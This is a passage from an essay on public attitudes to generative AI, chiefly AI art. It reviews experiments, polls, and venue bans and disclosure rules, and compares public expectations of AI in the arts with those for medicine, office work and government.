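In a second experiment, people who knew how the AI worked did not become more accepting after learning that some of the pictures had been exhibited, sold or praised. Bara concludes that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time. The experiments support this only modestly, since each had about 100 participants and measured opinions straight after the explanation. The explanation did not mention consent, so readers may have objected to the copying of a style, the lack of human work or something else. But the experiments do suggest that artists could change moral judgments by explaining how generators learn, without making people like the pictures less.

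In *Generative AI and Artists*, Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between imaginary T-shirts with AI-generated designs, and varied whether the artists who had contributed to a design received a royalty. They report that people were willing to pay much more when the artists did. Nobody had to spend any money, however, so the study may overstate what people would actually pay. The researchers also found that people slightly preferred pictures made with an artist's name in the prompt. Participants thus valued the imitation that many artists object to, but wanted the artist to share in the proceeds.

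British polling, though only a rough guide, shows no sign that a loud campaign by musicians, writers and artists against the government's copyright plan changed many minds. In October 2024, before the campaign, YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to 'scrape' content* (2024) put that question to 5,406 adults. It described scraping as automatically extracting content from publishers and artists to teach AI models "how to create similar content". YouGov's 2026 poll repeated the question to 9,816 adults in March, after the campaign, and the share giving each answer had changed by no more than four percentage points. The campaign may still have prevented a shift in the companies' favour.

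People don't seem unusually reluctant to make pictures with AI, as they should be if artists' moral objections had spread widely. In YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026), a survey of 1,082 Americans in April 2026, 31% had used AI to create or edit images and 37% would not consider it. The same share would not consider using AI for tasks at work, and 52% would not consider having it write an email to someone. Many of those who refuse to make images with AI may share the artists' objections, but they could also have no need for pictures.

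### Rules that apply to people who were never persuaded

Artists have had more visible success in changing rules. In January 2026, San Diego Comic-Con banned AI art from its art show after artists complained about a policy that had let exhibitors display but not sell it. The same month, the music shop Bandcamp banned music made wholly or largely with AI. In December 2025, the association that runs the Nebula Awards for science fiction proposed letting authors enter books written partly with AI if they disclosed it. Writers objected, and within days the association ruled such books out.

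Other organisations require or allow disclosure. Since January 2024, developers who sell games on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, have had to declare their use of generative AI, and Steam shows the declaration to customers. Spotify has also begun to let musicians mark songs made with AI, according to Conjointly.

Such rules can affect the market even if buyers never think about training data. People rate work lower when they know AI made it but often can't tell by looking, so a reliable label can lower their ratings. Labels are also popular with people who are otherwise indifferent. Sostav's *59% опрошенных россиян выступают против использования ИИ в искусстве* (2026) reports a Russian survey in which 93% wanted some marking of AI content, but 63% would not pay more for work made only by people. The survey came from a music service and a technology website and may not represent Russians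 in general.

There seem to be no published measurements of sales before and after any of the bans, so how much these rules change sales is largely unknown. Individual cases are hard to interpret. In December 2025, the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its developers had used some AI-generated images during production. The game had already sold millions of copies, and it won Game of the Year at the larger Game Awards the same month. Protests do not necessarily deter buyers either. More than 6,000 artists opposed an auction of AI art at Christie's in early 2025, but it raised over $700,000, more than the auction house had estimated. The protest may have publicised the sale.

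The closest available measurements of an effect come from advertising. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes research in which telling people that an advertisement was made with AI lowered the share who clicked on it by 2.23 percentage points. That would be a serious loss if 5% normally clicked and a modest one if 20% did. The effect was stronger for handmade products, where buyers are paying partly for human work. Another study found no harm from a text label. According to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*, about 70% of viewers liked video advertisements with a text label, compared with 63% without a label and 56% with an icon label. Advertisements are a poor guide to whether people will buy a print or a novel, since few people value an advertisement for the person who made it.

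Governments have responded to creators as well. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) attributes the UK government's retreat from its opt-out plan to a significant backlash. TechRadar reports that 88% of the self-selected respondents to the government's consultation wanted AI developers to need permission. Ministers changed course because organised creators objected strongly, although YouGov's figures for the general public had hardly changed. The retreat may also be partial. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) notes that some respondents proposed narrower exceptions, such as one for commercial scientific research.

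In Australia, the creative industries' campaign *Not AI's to Take* (2026) had 13,530 signatures in November 2026, roughly one for every 2,000 Australians. The campaign says the government has ruled out one proposal to weaken copyright but could still adopt others. In the ARIA poll, 52% said they would be more likely to vote for a party that kept the permission rule. People often tell pollsters that an issue will affect their vote when it won't, but the figure still gives politicians little reason to oppose the artists.

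A rule of this kind can last without broad enthusiasm if few people feel strongly enough to fight it. The rule also makes public acceptance harder to observe, because the sales of a shop that stocks no AI music cannot show whether customers would have bought any.

### Medicine, offices and government

Americans expect very different effects from AI in different areas. The table shows some of the 13 areas in Annenberg's surveys. The last column is the share who expected a positive effect over the next ten years minus the share who expected a negative one.

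| Area | Positive | Negative | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% | +41 |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% | −7 |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% | −11 |
| The creative arts | 22% | 43% | −21 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 12% | 51% | −39 |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | −63 |

Annenberg asked about medicine, government and the arts in spring 2026 and about the rest in summer, so small differences between the two sets of areas mean little. But eight of the 13 areas, including jobs and children's safety online, had worse results than the creative arts, so the arts are clearly not where the public is most pessimistic. A forecast based on artists' views would overstate public pessimism about medical research and understate it about privacy.

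The forecast should fail for medical research because most of the artists' reasons don't apply there. Patients stand to gain from a new drug, and few of them are researchers whose jobs or skills AI might devalue. Even among Americans who had not used AI in the past month, 31% expected it to have a positive effect on medical research and 27% expected a negative one. People are warier when AI deals with them personally. In YouGov's American survey, 42% would not consider getting health advice from AI, a larger share than would not consider making a picture with it.

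The artists' objection to training could still apply in medicine. If a hospital let a company train a diagnostic program on patients' records without asking the patients, they might want the program but resent how the company built it. Their complaint would mainly be about privacy and the lack of consent, so better diagnoses might not resolve it.

Office workers usually choose AI for a practical benefit. In Pew's February survey, 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work. Thirty percent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it, while the rest saw no effect or did not use them. The gap was much smaller for creativity, with 21% saying chatbots helped and 11% saying they hurt. Acceptance models should therefore predict office use better than they predict artists' attitudes, at least until employers use AI to cut jobs or record their staff,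 as Meta did.

People have less choice over AI in government. An illustrator can leave a website, but someone who claims a state benefit can't take the claim to another government. The theory of procedural justice predicts that claimants will care whether officials explain a decision and let them challenge it, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than a person. Annenberg asked only whether services would become more effective, so its results don't test that prediction.

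Opposition can also grow for reasons unrelated to artists. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer 2026. Opposition rose by about as much among people who answered both surveys, while their general expectations of AI hardly changed over the same four months.
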